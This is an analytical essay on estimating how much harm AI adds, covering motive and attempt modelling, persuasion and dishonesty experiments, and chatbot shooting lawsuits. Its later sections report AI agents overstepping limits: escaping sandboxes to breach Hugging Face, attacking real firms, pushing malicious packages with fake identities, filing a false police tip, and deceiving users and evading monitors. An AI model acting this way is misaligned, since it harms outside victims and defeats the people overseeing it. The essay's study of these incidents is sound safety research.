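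For biological attacks, estimates of the harm AI adds can depend more on assumptions about how often people will be motivated to attempt one than on anything trials measure. Suppose AI raises an attacker's chance of causing an epidemic from 1% to 2%, and an epidemic kills a million people. AI then adds 100 expected deaths a year if there is one attempt every century, but 10,000 if there is one every year. Even a perfect trial, which could establish the rise from 1% to 2%, couldn't establish how often people will attempt attacks.

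Experts can give a single number for new attackers without saying how many of those people already wanted to attack. That number alone isn't enough to work out how much harm AI would add if people's motives stayed the same.

### What could replace the guesses?

A critic in *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, an online discussion of SaferAI's method, suggested skipping the modelling and asking experts directly how much harm an AI model would do. The critic argued that this would work especially well when the experts knew more about the AI model than just its test scores. One of the method's developers replied that relying on two tests was probably its main limitation. Some experts had complained that a test task had little to do with the step they were estimating. The developers are working on adding simulated networks, incident records and transcripts of what AI models do.

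Breaking the problem into parts is still useful because it shows where people disagree, and some parts can be checked. A direct forecast of 1.5% doesn't show whether the forecaster expects many incompetent attackers or a few skilled ones. But slight biases in a long chain of estimates can compound into a large error in the total. A reasonable check would be to ask for both kinds of estimate and investigate any large gap between them.

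For cybercrime, real data could replace many of the guesses. Anterola and colleagues suggest using insurance claims, victim surveys and the records of companies that respond to break-ins. Simulated attacks, preferably with defenders present, could supply success rates. Independent auditors could measure how often people get around identity checks, monitoring and refusals, replacing the assumptions about access. Laws in California and the European Union that require companies to report serious incidents may also help.

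Murray and colleagues propose publishing predictions before uplift trials begin, so that the results can test the risk models. Security companies could also look for the changes the models predict. For instance, one risk model predicts substantially more ransomware attacks per gang once AI can do every BountyBench task. If that rise doesn't appear, the model needs revising. Even if it does, AI may not be the cause, because criminals' methods, defences and AI models change at the same time.

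More laboratory trials could improve estimates of how likely a biological attack is to succeed. But there have been so few past attempts that no dataset is likely to show how many people would try. Researchers can still calculate the expected harm for several assumed numbers of attempts and publish all the results, so that readers can see how much the answer depends on that assumption.

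## Does access to AI change what people intend or attempt?

Comparing harm with and without AI while holding motives fixed assumes that AI doesn't change people's motives, but it may. Some people who already wanted to cause harm may attempt it because AI makes it easier. Others may find it easier to act against their scruples if a machine does the work. A chatbot might also give someone a new wish to hurt people.

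Splitting the number of attempts into three parts helps to keep these apart:

*N* = people with a motive × share who act on it × attempts by each

An AI agent that makes fraud easier doesn't change how many people have a motive to commit it, but a larger share of them act, and each makes more attempts. The agent's capability causes this increase. If using AI weakens people's scruples, a larger share of those who already have a motive will act, but capability may have little to do with it, because they could often have done the same thing without AI. If a chatbot persuades someone to want to do harm, the number of people with a motive rises. Persuasiveness is a capability, so AI is still a cause of the harm, but a comparison that holds motives fixed will miss this effect.

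Suppose that 10,000 people want to commit a certain crime, 1% of them act, and each of those makes two attempts a year, for a total of 200. If AI raises the share who act to 2%, the number of attempts doubles. AI could also double attempts by making another 10,000 people want to commit the crime, assuming that 1% of them act too. When far more people have a motive than act on it, a small loss of restraint can therefore add more attempts than persuading many new people to want the crime. But someone whom a chatbot has encouraged for weeks may be much more likely to act than the 1% assumed here.

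### Does a gun on the table make people more aggressive?

Psychologists have asked a similar question about guns. Berkowitz and LePage (1967), in *Weapons as Aggression-Eliciting Stimuli*, tested 100 male students at the University of Wisconsin. Each believed that he and another student were judging each other's written ideas by giving electric shocks, from one for very good work to ten for very bad. The other student, who was working with the experimenters, gave at least half of the participants seven shocks to make them angry and gave the rest one. Each participant then took his turn at the shock key, and for some, a shotgun and a revolver lay beside it.

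| What lay beside the key | Average shocks given after receiving one | Average shocks given after receiving seven |
|---|---|---|
| Guns said to belong to the other student | 2.60 | 6.07 |
| Guns said to belong to someone else | 2.20 | 5.67 |
| Nothing | 3.07 | 4.67 |
| Badminton racquets | Not tested | 4.60 |

Angry men gave up to 30% more shocks when guns were present, while men who weren't angry gave slightly fewer. If the result is right, the guns intensified anger that something else had provoked. But the result was fragile. Among the angry men, only those who thought the guns belonged to the other student gave significantly more shocks than those who saw an empty table. The total length of the shocks didn't differ reliably among the angry groups. Berkowitz and LePage had also discarded the results of 39 other students, including 21 who were excluded because they suspected that the other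 student was working with the experimenters.

Dozens of studies of this "weapons effect" followed. In a 2018 meta-analysis, the psychologist Arlin James Benjamin and two colleagues combined 151 estimates from 78 studies with 7,668 participants. On average, the presence of weapons increased aggressive thoughts, hostile interpretations of other people's behaviour, and aggression itself, but not angry feelings. Some of these averages did not hold up when the researchers accounted for publication bias, which arises when studies that find an effect are more likely to be published.

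In November 2017 the journal had already issued an *Expression of Concern* (2017), a formal warning to readers, about the version of the paper then online. Retraction Watch reported in *After losing two video game-violence papers, co-author’s weapons paper is flagged* that the researchers had found errors affecting at least one main conclusion. Benjamin told the site that readers should be much more cautious about the effect on behaviour.

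Benjamin later became even more sceptical. His *Revisiting the weapons effect database* (2019) covered only people whom experimenters had strongly provoked, the group in which the effect was supposed to appear. Studies by Berkowitz's former students and collaborators found larger effects than independent studies did, and the spread of their results suggested that studies finding no effect were missing. Benjamin called the analysis basic, but it went against his own published work, and he concluded that the behavioural result from 1967 might be "something of an urban myth".

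Phillips and Maume's interviews with prisoners left open whether guns help to create the intent to attack, and these experiments give little reason to think they do. The experiments have no bearing on whether gunshots kill more often than stabbings. They are also a poor guide to AI, because the proposed explanation for the effect is that people associate guns with violence, and few people associate chatbots with it. But a chatbot might influence people in ways that a gun on a table can't, because it can argue, encourage and take instructions.

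### People who already wanted to try

A crime's difficulty mostly keeps out people with little skill, so they are the people an easier method should attract. The novice who breached 14 companies with commercial agents may be an example, and the agents' success at solving a set of hacking challenges for under $20 suggests that the barrier is now much lower. But nobody has counted the newcomers, and the cybercrime experts Murray and colleagues consulted disagreed about whether lack of skill had kept people out.

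It is also hard to show that a newcomer's motive predates their access to AI. Someone who spent years asking for help on hacking forums, and succeeded only after getting an agent, clearly had the motive already. Someone with no such history may have wanted to steal only after learning that theft had become easy. Whether that motive counts as new depends on how it is defined, because the person may always have wanted other people's money but only recently wanted to break into a company. Researchers who claim to hold motives fixed therefore have to say how narrowly they define them.

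AI may also weaken the link between the number of attackers and the number of attacks. In estimating the harm from cybercrime, Anterola and colleagues treat the attacks AI adds as a fraction of those that would happen anyway. They acknowledge that their estimate may be too low if agents can run whole attacks at machine speed, because the number of attacks could then depend on what the AI can do rather than on how many people use it.

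Suppose 1,000 attackers each make 20 attempts a year, or 20,000 in all. A 25% increase would add 5,000 attempts. If each attacker had an agent that made 20 attempts a day, the total would be 7.3 million a year. Harm would rise by much less than that, because the agents would soon run out of easy targets and get in one another's way, and computing power costs money. Arresting half the attackers would also achieve less than it does now if the rest could make up the difference by running more agents.

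### Letting a machine do the cheating

People who wouldn't lie themselves may be willing to let a machine lie for them. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a game in which people see ten die rolls and earn one US cent for every point they report. In the first experiment, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or had a simple program do it.

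| How the rolls were reported | Approximate share of people who were honest |
|---|---|
| The person reported them | 95% |
| The person wrote exact rules for the program | 75% |
| The person chose example data to train the program | 50% |
| The person set a dial between accuracy and profit | 15% |

The program gave nobody a new ability, since anyone could have typed a 6 ten times. But some people had to ask for a lie more openly than others. Someone who writes a rule turning every 1 into a 6 is plainly telling the program to cheat, whereas someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the details to the program. In a second experiment, 801 people could choose whether to use the program. About half did, and their honesty followed almost the same pattern.

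Part of the drop to 15% comes from how honesty was scored. The dial had seven settings, and only the one at the accuracy end counted as honest, so people choosing at random would have been counted as honest about 14% of the time. The extra cheating is still real, because Köbis and colleagues found the same overall pattern when they measured how much people overstated the rolls.

The effect on scruples was much smaller when people gave AI instructions in ordinary language, as most people now do. When 390 people wrote instructions for both a human assistant and an AI model, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, with no clear difference between those for the human and those for the AI. In a later experiment, participants' earnings were subject to a tax that went to the Red Cross. On average, people wanted a machine to declare 82.9% of their income and a human assistant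 to declare 85.0%, a small but statistically significant difference.

When told to cheat as much as possible, human assistants obeyed about 25% to 40% of the time, even though they lost money by refusing. The four AI models obeyed about 60% of the time in the tax experiment and 95% in the die game. The wish to cheat was the same in both cases, so the outcome depended on the assistant. This closely parallels the instrumentality effect, with the assistant in place of the weapon. AI could therefore increase dishonesty even if it made nobody more willing to ask for it, because an employer who wants false accounts no longer needs to find an employee who will write them.

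Those models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old. Warnings reduced their compliance. The most effective warning was a blunt ban on the specific kind of cheating, added to the end of the user's instructions, but a developer can't write such a ban for every possible misdeed.

The tax experiment repeated the main finding in a more realistic setting, but the same team ran it, and no independent replication appears to have come out yet. Related studies have mixed results. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* found that delegation made people more cooperative, though it also cites an experiment in which people cheated about three times as much when dealing with a machine as with a person. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, people dealing with an AI model in another person's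 place were about as generous when that person had chosen to delegate as when the model had taken over at random.

All these experiments involved small stakes. Someone who will let a program overstate a die roll for a few cents won't necessarily let one hurt a person, and the results probably carry over better to fraud than to violence. A business owner who tells an agent to maximise profit, and doesn't ask how, is in much the same position as the people who turned the dial. He might never intend to defraud anyone, so if the agent commits fraud, it is hard to say whether that is misuse.

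### Can a chatbot give someone a motive?

AI can change what people think and do in some circumstances. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people. In written conversations about British policy, championship debaters moved people's opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a neutral chat, and AI moved them 4.6 points further. Its advantage seems to come from the amount of information it can produce. AI wrote about 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54, and when the researchers limited it to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. People were also bad at noticing false claims.

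The last experiment measured behaviour by letting people give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children after a conversation with an AI model or a professional fundraiser. Compared with a conversation about something else, AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the fundraisers by 6.6 pence.

The effects on opinions and donations both faded. AI's effect on opinions fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 over five to ten months. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new decision to give. This is somewhat reassuring about crimes that take a year to prepare, but not about an attack someone could carry out the same evening.

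Everyone in these experiments had agreed to a conversation with someone who was trying to persuade them. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested a chatbot that tried to persuade people without telling them. They built the chatbot and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever it could raise the subject naturally. The other groups had an ordinary chatbot, and one of them also had a single, openly persuasive conversation at the end.

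Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point, which is within the margin of error. The single open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a more sensitive measure that combined three questions, the covert effect was barely detectable, about a tenth the size of the open conversation's.

The covert chatbot had less effect partly because four in ten people in its group never had a conversation in which it mentioned basic income, although the researchers had picked a topic that comes up easily and added features to encourage it. Even people who did hear the arguments changed their views much less than those who had the open conversation, probably because a passing remark is less persuasive than a sustained discussion. Although the covert chatbot was restrained, its users rated it as more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

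A chatbot, then, has few chances to change most people's minds about a subject they never bring up. But someone who talks to it every night about the people he hates gives it many chances, so the long conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues studied may be the better comparison for him.

Both studies measured things far removed from violence. Giving away a few pence of an unexpected bonus costs almost nothing, and other people approve of it, whereas killing someone risks prison or death, and most people find the idea abhorrent. People also hold opinions on basic income less firmly than the belief that murder is wrong. Researchers in both studies instructed the AI to persuade, while developers train commercial chatbots to refuse to encourage violence. A likelier danger, which neither study tested, is a chatbot that agrees too readily with a disturbed person's beliefs.

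Rare reactions are also hard to detect from averages. If none of 3,160 people became violent, the true rate could still be as high as about one in a thousand, at the 95% confidence level. Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week. If a chatbot gave a violent motive to one in ten million of 500 million users, that would be 50 people, and no experiment of a practical size could detect the effect.

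### What the court cases allege

The most direct claims that chatbots have encouraged violence come from lawsuits against OpenAI. The allegations are serious, but no court or official inquiry appears to have found that a chatbot caused an attack.

On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people and injured dozens in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, then killed herself. OpenAI had flagged and banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025, after she repeatedly described gun violence. IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026) summarises press reports that employees discussed whether to tell the police and decided against it. A later report claimed that ChatGPT had told her how to get around OpenAI's moderation and make a 3D-printed gun.

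Victims and their families accuse OpenAI of negligence and of aiding and abetting the shooter. They allege that the company knew she was planning an attack and made a "conscious decision" not to warn anyone (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Faces New Lawsuits Linked to Shooting at Canadian School*, 2026). The province is also suing.

OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the cases. It argues that it does not share a psychotherapist's duty to warn when a patient threatens an identifiable person. It also accuses the plaintiffs of quoting the conversations selectively, and says ChatGPT refused her requests more than 1,800 times and suggested professional help more than 500 times. By its account, she eventually complained about the newer versions and wrote that she would switch to other AI tools, and her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90%.

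These figures come from a company defending itself, and they don't settle much even if accurate. A count of refusals doesn't show what ChatGPT told her when it did answer. The number also suggests she kept asking. If she did move to another system, OpenAI's records can't show what help she got there.

*OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (The News International, 2026) reported that a US judge refused in early December to keep the shooter's ChatGPT conversations secret. The ruling does not decide whether ChatGPT contributed to the shooting or whether OpenAI is liable.

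Two other cases make different claims about motive. A suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the attack, and the widow of one victim says the chatbot helped the gunman plan it. OpenAI replies that it could not have known what he intended, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Another suit, described in Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot*, alleges that ChatGPT fed a North Carolina woman delusions that her husband was abusive and would leave her with nothing in a divorce, then wrote a personalised plan for murdering him. If that were proved, the chatbot would have supplied both a motive and a means. By contrast, the claim that OpenAI failed to call the police about Van Rootselaar could succeed even if ChatGPT did not influence what she wanted.

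The number of lawsuits does not measure how often AI changes what people intend or attempt. Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits* that OpenAI faced more than 50 such suits by September 2026, but 30 of them had just been filed over a single shooting in Tumbler Ridge. Some attackers will also have used a chatbot by coincidence. If half of all adults use one, we should expect about half of attackers to have used one too, even if chatbots never influenced anyone.

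Chat logs can help show whether a person had a plan before they started using a chatbot. If someone described a plan in their first conversation, the chatbot didn't give them the idea, though it may have strengthened their resolve. If the plan developed over months of conversation, the chatbot may have encouraged it, or the person may have confided more as their own thinking got worse. Telling these two explanations apart would require a comparison with similar people who had no chatbot, which a single case can't provide.

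### When AI prevents an attempt

Court cases can show harm but not prevention, because nobody sues when a chatbot talks someone out of a shooting. A refusal may stop a person who was only half serious, and a suggestion to get help may reach someone who has told nobody else. A chatbot's persuasive ability could also weaken a grievance rather than strengthen it. Velez and colleagues cite a review of nine trials in which conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations, a larger effect than that of the open conversation in their own study. The review doesn't show that a chatbot can talk someone out of violence, for the same reasons that the donation experiment doesn't show that it can talk someone into it.

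AI can also expose people who plan harm, because companies can see what users write to their chatbots. OpenAI noticed Van Rootselaar's account about eight months before the shooting and had information it could have reported to the police. It is unknown whether a warning would have prevented the shooting.

Reporting every suspicious user would mean reporting many innocent people, because planned violence is so rare. Suppose a chatbot has 500 million users, 50 of whom are planning an attack. A detection system that catches 90% of the plotters and wrongly flags one in 100,000 of the other users would flag 45 plotters and about 5,000 innocent people, so fewer than 1% of its warnings would be right. Human reviewers could remove many of the false alarms, but novelists and frightened people also write about violence at length, and some of them would stop confiding in a chatbot if their conversations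 might be reported to the police. Plotters who knew about the system could switch to an open-weight model on their own computers.

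## What if no human intends the harm?

Weapon studies and uplift trials start with a person who has a real or assigned harmful goal. Criminologists could work with two factors, the attacker's intent and the weapon, because a gun has no aims. When everyone who builds and uses an AI agent means well, the remaining danger comes from the agent's capability and a third factor, its propensity to take harmful actions.

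The expected-harm formula has room for this. When nobody intends the harm, the attempts (*N*) come from the system, and

*N* = *O* × *q*

where *O* is the number of occasions in a year on which the system could take the harmful action, and *q* is its propensity. Suppose a company's agents carry out a million tasks a year, a harmful shortcut is open to them in 1% of those tasks, and they take it one time in a thousand. That makes ten attempts a year without a single hostile person.

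Capability affects *O*, because a system can take a shortcut only if it can find one. The people who decide what the system can reach also affect *O*. For example, an agent with no internet connection can't attack a stranger's server, however reckless it is.

### Harmful users and misaligned systems

A user may mean harm or mean well, and a system may be compliant or misaligned, which gives four combinations:

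| | Compliant system | Misaligned system |
|---|---|---|
| User means harm | The Seoul suspect allegedly uses an agent to break into 60 companies | An experimental model cooperates with malicious people and sabotages safety tools |
| User means well | An agent running a power grid overloads a line because it has no information that the line needs maintenance | OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face to cheat on a test |

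The power-grid example comes from Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* reports that Anthropic trained the experimental model on real coding environments, and that the model began to hide its intentions and help malicious people although nobody had trained or instructed it to. Someone who wants to misuse a well-aligned system has to get around its refusals, but a system like this one may not refuse.

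Disobedience isn't always harmful. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) described a simulation in which an agent called Atlas took evidence of a problem to a fictional chief executive, who replied that he had decided to proceed. Atlas wrote that it respected his decision. It then tried to alert outside researchers and, when that failed, helped a junior employee leak the evidence. If the chief executive was ignoring a real danger, the leak might have protected people. But Atlas also misled him, and an agent willing to do that may do it when it is mistaken about the danger.

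### Means, motive and opportunity

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, examined whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had the means, motive and opportunity to start a rogue deployment. A rogue deployment is a group of agents that runs by itself without any person's knowledge or permission.

Means covers the harmful actions agents could take, which is capability. Motive covers whether they might attempt such actions. This is close to propensity and doesn't imply that an agent has feelings or wishes. Opportunity covers whether an attempt could succeed, given the company's safeguards. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's written reasoning, and shared private information about how the company used and monitored AI.

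On means, METR's *Progress Report* (2026) found that agents could complete some software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent. On motive, the report found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the task, or to appear to have finished it.

METR concluded that agents in February and March 2026 plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one running if the company had seriously tried to shut it down. METR expected agents to become much more capable of this within months.

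METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents took steps that clearly went against the user's intention. In 25 of them, the agent both overstepped its task and deceived someone, and in five it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. METR also judged more than 100 solutions to its own test tasks to be cheating.

These cases show that such behaviour happens, but not how often, because METR picked the most interesting ones and didn't count the uneventful runs. They also can't be used to rank companies. Of the 24 cases from public documents, 21 come from Anthropic, but that may only mean that Anthropic publishes more about its models' misbehaviour. METR had Claude Opus 4.7 score the severity of each case, including the seven in which that model misbehaved.

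Cheating on a task also falls far short of setting up a rogue deployment. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. Anthropic has found models taking harmful actions in artificial scenarios about blackmail, corporate espionage and murder, but METR gave such demonstrations little weight. Still, a rogue deployment wouldn't require a wish for power, because an agent might start one if it needed more computing resources to finish an ordinary job.

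The companies volunteered for the assessment. Any of them could have withdrawn without the public finding out, and they could redact private information, but they had no right to approve the public report. METR acknowledges that it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, but says it stands by its conclusions.

### Agents that reached other people's systems

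In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models with deliberately reduced safeguards, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, on an internal evaluation called ExploitGym. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), OpenAI described the models as "hyperfocused" on getting the solution. They escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and then broke into Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into OpenAI's internal systems and read 956 stored secrets.

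The break-in required both capability and propensity. A model that couldn't find the flaw would have stayed inside, but capability doesn't explain why the models used the flaw. A human tester with the same skill would normally know not to steal from another company to pass a test.

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. It found three incidents, which it described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), and later a fourth. In each, a model was playing capture the flag, an exercise in which it has to break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The prompts set no limits on where to look and stated that the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In the first three incidents, the models broke into real organisations with basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords,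 so these break-ins took much less skill than OpenAI's.

In July Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, since the models had been told that everything was simulated. By September it had changed its mind and thought that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured carrying on, and had recklessly pursued the task even when this could do harm. It also regretted drawing strong conclusions about what the models believed from what they wrote. Criminologists face the same difficulty when they ask prisoners about their intentions.

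The best evidence comes from experiments in which Anthropic restarted a model partway through its run, changed the evidence or instructions it could see, and recorded what it did next. Each comparison used the same model, so its capability stayed fixed. The results differed from model to model.

Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that happened to share a name with the fictional target of an exercise. The model identified the company as real in its written reasoning, but treated it as part of the exercise. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Clear instructions about which systems were off limits might therefore have prevented much of the harm.

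Instructions explain less of what Claude Mythos 5 did. It set out to publish a malicious software package on PyPI, the public library from which most Python programmers install code. It needed an email address to open an account, so it looked for a phone number to register one and tried to find money to pay for it. When that failed, it used a disposable email service. Fifteen real systems installed the package, and the model used credentials stolen from one of them to get into a security company's database. Early in the run, it had written that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". In the reruns, stronger signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but barely changed its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

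An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it worked out that the company was real. Anthropic first took this as a hopeful sign, but the model kept attacking in most of the reruns, so its restraint may have been luck. In the fourth incident, which Anthropic has studied less closely, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task.

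### Fake identities and a false police tip

UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. AISI had deliberately switched on internet access so that agents could download tools. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious sequence, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. The attempt failed because a maintainer spotted the code and rejected it.

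The instructions were partly to blame. Errors in some prompts led the agent to conclude that the task had no solution within the rules. AISI had also not told agents to avoid deceiving outsiders, though a human tester would hardly need to be told not to invent people to trick a stranger. But the agent also behaved this way in some runs where it had everything it needed. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, later rebuilt the exercise as a simulation. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. This is strong evidence of a harmful propensity, because the model could give the right answer and still act against it.

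In October, Anthropic disclosed four kinds of lesser actions in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its page-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic judged that the actions had minimal impact and were much less severe than the earlier break-ins.

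On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages, Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported. On a page about an unsolved homicide, it used a Philadelphia police form to submit a tip that it might have seen someone matching the description, though the page contained no description. Its instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data or submitting anything destructive, but they didn't prohibit submitting forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The police system flagged the tip as spam, and nobody investigated it.

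Filling in a form takes almost no skill, so capability explains very little here. Careless instructions are the most obvious cause of the tip, since a rule against submitting forms would probably have prevented it, but nothing in them required the model to invent a witness. Propensity probably accounts for more of the workarounds than missing instructions do, because a fee or a limit on a tool already means the user should go no further, and Claude went around it.

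### Why propensity is hard to measure

Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 runs in which a model could have obtained internet access. Models broke into real organisations in six of them, or about one in 23,500. At AISI, agents took unsanctioned actions in one run out of twelve. The two rates aren't directly comparable as measures of recklessness, because AISI had given every agent an open connection, while most of Anthropic's runs probably offered no way out. AISI also counted attempts, whereas Anthropic counted break-ins.

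To measure propensity, researchers have to divide the number of harmful actions by the number of chances the system had to take one, and more capable systems have more chances. Suppose an older model finds a way out of its test environment in 20 of 1,000 runs and uses it in 10. A newer model finds a way out in 400 runs and uses it in 80. Escapes have risen eightfold, but propensity has fallen from 50% to 20%. Someone who counted only escapes would think the newer model was less well aligned.

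Even this calculation assumes that researchers can tell when a system has found a way out. If a system never tries, they have no record of whether it could have succeeded. Searching for a way out may also be part of the misbehaviour. If so, dividing by the number of discoveries leaves out some of the propensity that researchers want to measure.

Researchers can partly solve this by giving every model the same opportunity. Anthropic built an exercise that any model could solve, but only by going outside the permitted scope. However, models may recognize that the opportunity is staged. In Anthropic's exercise, the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. They might have stopped if the targets had been real, but Mythos 5 had made the same statement while attacking real systems.

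Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions that it is a simulation. That seems right, because a model that excuses harm by calling the situation a simulation could use the same excuse when the victims are real. Good behaviour in a simulation is weaker evidence than it looks, since the model may behave well only because it has detected a test.

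Asking the model doesn't settle the question either. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the evidence from the original run, one piece at a time and without the earlier context. These copies were much more likely than the original to recognise that the system was real. When Anthropic asked follow-up questions about possible harm, the model was more willing to admit the harm if told that no outside observer would see its answers.

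Anthropic's tests before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. None had combined an exercise that had no permitted solution with mixed signals about whether the targets were real. A low propensity to misbehave in tests shows only how a system behaves in situations that somebody thought to test.

### Do more capable systems misbehave more?

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs in the AISI exercise. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 1 of 35. The other five models did so in none of the remaining 44 runs, but they may have lacked the ability rather than the inclination. If the runs were independent, a gap as large as the one between Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol would arise by chance about 2% of the time. They weren't fully independent, though, because one agent left public instructions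 and accounts that later agents found and used.

Newer models did better in Anthropic's staged exercise. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic also found that biased reasoning had generally decreased across its released models. It suspects changes in training are responsible, and biased reasoning became less common when Anthropic added more alignment training.

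XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the newer models improved because of better training or because they were better at noticing the test. If noticing the test is the reason, some of the apparent fall in propensity is a rise in capability.

These results are evidence against the idea that misbehaviour must rise with capability. They don't show that capability makes systems safer, because the newer models were also trained differently. To isolate the effect of capability, researchers would have to compare models that differ in capability but have had the same alignment training.

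Harm can also increase when propensity falls. If propensity drops from 80% to 30%, the system attempts the harmful action about 2.7 times less often. But if the newer system is four times as likely to succeed when it tries, the expected harm still rises by half. METR based its forecast that rogue deployments would become more robust on capability, so the forecast could come true even if agents became better behaved.

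### Should misuse and misalignment be one category?

Richard Ngo, drawing on research he did at OpenAI, has proposed dropping the distinction between misuse and misalignment. In his talk *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, he argued that as AI systems become agents, misusing one will mostly mean telling it to do something by itself. After that instruction, the process will look much the same as if the system had started on its own, so he doubts that the first step should determine how people classify the danger.

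He also gave technical reasons. Developers need to monitor users to catch misuse and AI systems to catch misalignment, and they can use many of the same tools for both. Detecting a system that will suddenly switch to a hidden aim is like detecting one that someone has secretly programmed to misbehave on a signal. A hidden message that makes one AI system corrupt another resembles a jailbreak, in which a person words a request to get past a system's refusals.

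Ngo's other argument was that threats should be sorted by their scale. States have built many of the worst weapons, and a state will have powerful AI whether or not companies publish theirs. If states are the main threat from biological weapons, open models might help by strengthening everyone else's defences, whereas the usual focus on terrorists is a reason to restrict those models. Similarly, a misaligned system on one obscure server is a very different danger from the same system throughout an army. Ngo would also speak of "misaligned coalitions", groups of humans and AI systems that try to seize power illegitimately. It often wouldn't matter whether the humans or the AI systems were in charge.

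The events of 2026 support part of his case. Anthropic found that the filters it uses to stop people from hacking with Claude would have blocked its three main incidents, although no person had wanted those attacks. Companies also struggle to keep the categories apart. Anthropic (2025) excluded threats in which deliberate human harm is central from an assessment of sabotage by its models. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) describes a later assessment that also looked mainly at what models do by themselves. Yet that assessment reported that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 had knowingly given small amounts of help towards chemical weapons and other serious crimes in tests.

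None of the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic or AISI fits Ngo's definition of a misaligned coalition, because nobody was trying to seize power. An ordinary fraudster isn't trying to seize power either. Ngo's category suits the largest dangers, but it would exclude most of the harm that has already happened.

The distinction also matters in practice. The threat of prison can deter an extortionist, but there is no reason to think it deters a model, although fines may make the model's developer more careful. Misuse and misalignment also require different evidence. Investigators trying to prove misuse need to know who the user was and what he wanted, while researchers trying to diagnose misalignment can rerun the same model from the same point hundreds of times.

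The remedies overlap less than Ngo's examples suggest. A company can ban an abusive customer, but there was no customer to ban when OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. Some monitors also have a weakness specific to misaligned systems. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness. These monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led them to treat the targets as simulated. The remedies can also conflict, since better alignment can make misuse easier.

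One way to tell the two risks apart is to imagine the same system with a well-meaning user. If the harm disappears, the original user's intent was necessary for it. If the harm remains, changing the user won't prevent it. A developer may use the same monitors for both risks but still need this test to decide what to fix afterwards.

### Mistakes and harms with no single culprit

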